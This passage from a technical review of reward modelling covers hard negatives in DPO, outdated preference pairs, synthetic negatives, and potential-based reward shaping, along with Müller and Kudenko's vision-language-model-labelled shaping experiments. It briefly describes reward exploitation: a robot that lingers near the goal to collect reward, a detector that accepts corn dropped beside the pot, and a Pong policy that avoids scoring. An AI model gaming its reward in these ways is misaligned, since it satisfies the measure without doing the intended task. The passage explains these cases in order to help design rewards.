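Two experiments that trained language models directly, without a reward model, suggest that most of the benefit comes from leaving out the easiest negatives. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) compared three sets of 5,000 examples for code completion, matched for programming language and type of error. Training on easy negatives gave a score of 32.7, medium ones 37.4 and hard ones 37.7. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), harder negatives also gave better models under repeated rounds of DPO. Sampling responses at a lower temperature made the negatives harder, but at very low temperatures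 the responses became too similar and performance dropped.

### Pairs that go out of date

As a policy improves, it stops making its old mistakes. Once a robot no longer drops the cup, the reward model usually scores holding the cup far above dropping it, so it learns almost nothing more from the old pairs that compare the two. Meanwhile, the policy may be making new mistakes that no pair contains.

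Old failures can also distort the reward. In TW-CRL, Li and colleagues keep adding new trajectories to the old ones. Suppose thirty early attempts passed through a doorway at the same step and then failed. Even if the policy now succeeds every time, it needs thirty successes through that doorway at that step to bring the average label there back to zero. HSRM would have a different problem if developers trained its generator. Training changes the hidden states that HSRM takes as input, so even an identical solution would produce different inputs. Li and Zhu avoided this by keeping the generators fixed.

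Some direct evidence supports collecting new pairs. Jain and colleagues got better results when they trained their reward model on the current generator's programs. Christiano and colleagues also tried asking for all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies. But new pairs don't reliably fix a bad policy, and they didn't fix those of Tien and colleagues.

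A strong policy may also fail too rarely to supply enough negatives. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) samples four wrong answers per problem from the language model, and if the model keeps answering correctly, a program makes wrong answers by changing an operator or a sign. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests reward models on agent tasks using near misses, which it makes by editing the text of high-scoring trajectories while leaving the recorded tool calls unchanged. An edited version can be ranked below its original as long as the edit really makes it worse, but its errors may not resemble those the policy would make.

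### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Developers can limit the damage from a mistaken or outdated reward model by using it only for guidance. Potential-based shaping keeps a base reward, such as 1 for success, and adds a term for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential Φ is an estimate of how promising a state is, and γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

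$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state's potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

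For example, with γ = 1, a robot might pass through states with potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 before it finishes. Its shaping rewards are then 0.3, 0.3 and −0.8, which add up to −0.2. Moving back and forth between the second and third states a hundred times would add nothing to the total. If the robot received the potentials themselves as rewards, each extra step near the goal would bring a reward of up to 0.8, and staying there could yield more total reward than finishing. The arbitrary level of a Bradley-Terry score is harmless here too, because the result holds for any potential.

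The base reward still has to be correct. If a success detector accepts corn that has fallen beside the pot, shaping preserves the policy that drops it there. The result also doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy quickly, or at all.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learned the potential from the preferences of a vision-language model with 8 or 16 billion parameters. They gave the model a short description of the goal and asked which of two images from the robot's attempts was closer to it. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to learn a score r for each image from these answers, and set the potential to 0.9σ(r), which is below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They kept collecting labels as the robot learned. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that changing the potential during training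 does not change the best policy.

The labels were 48% to 75% accurate across seven simulated tasks, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. In four of the tasks, the vision-language model picked the second image at least 80% of the time. Shaping still sped up learning in the five tasks with better-than-chance labels, and helped slightly in the other two. Müller and Kudenko also tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, by adding its learned score directly to the success reward. Of those five tasks, RL-VLM-F did about as well as shaping in two and interfered with learning in three.

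To find out how accurate the labels had to be, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave the wrong answer at a chosen rate. In a door-opening task, with 20 runs per setting, learning became clearly faster once at least 60% of the labels were correct. Policies trained with entirely wrong labels learned more slowly at first than those trained with only the success reward, but eventually overtook them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping made the robot explore more, even though it pointed away from the goal. Learning faster than with the success reward alone is therefore weak evidence that the preferences were accurate.
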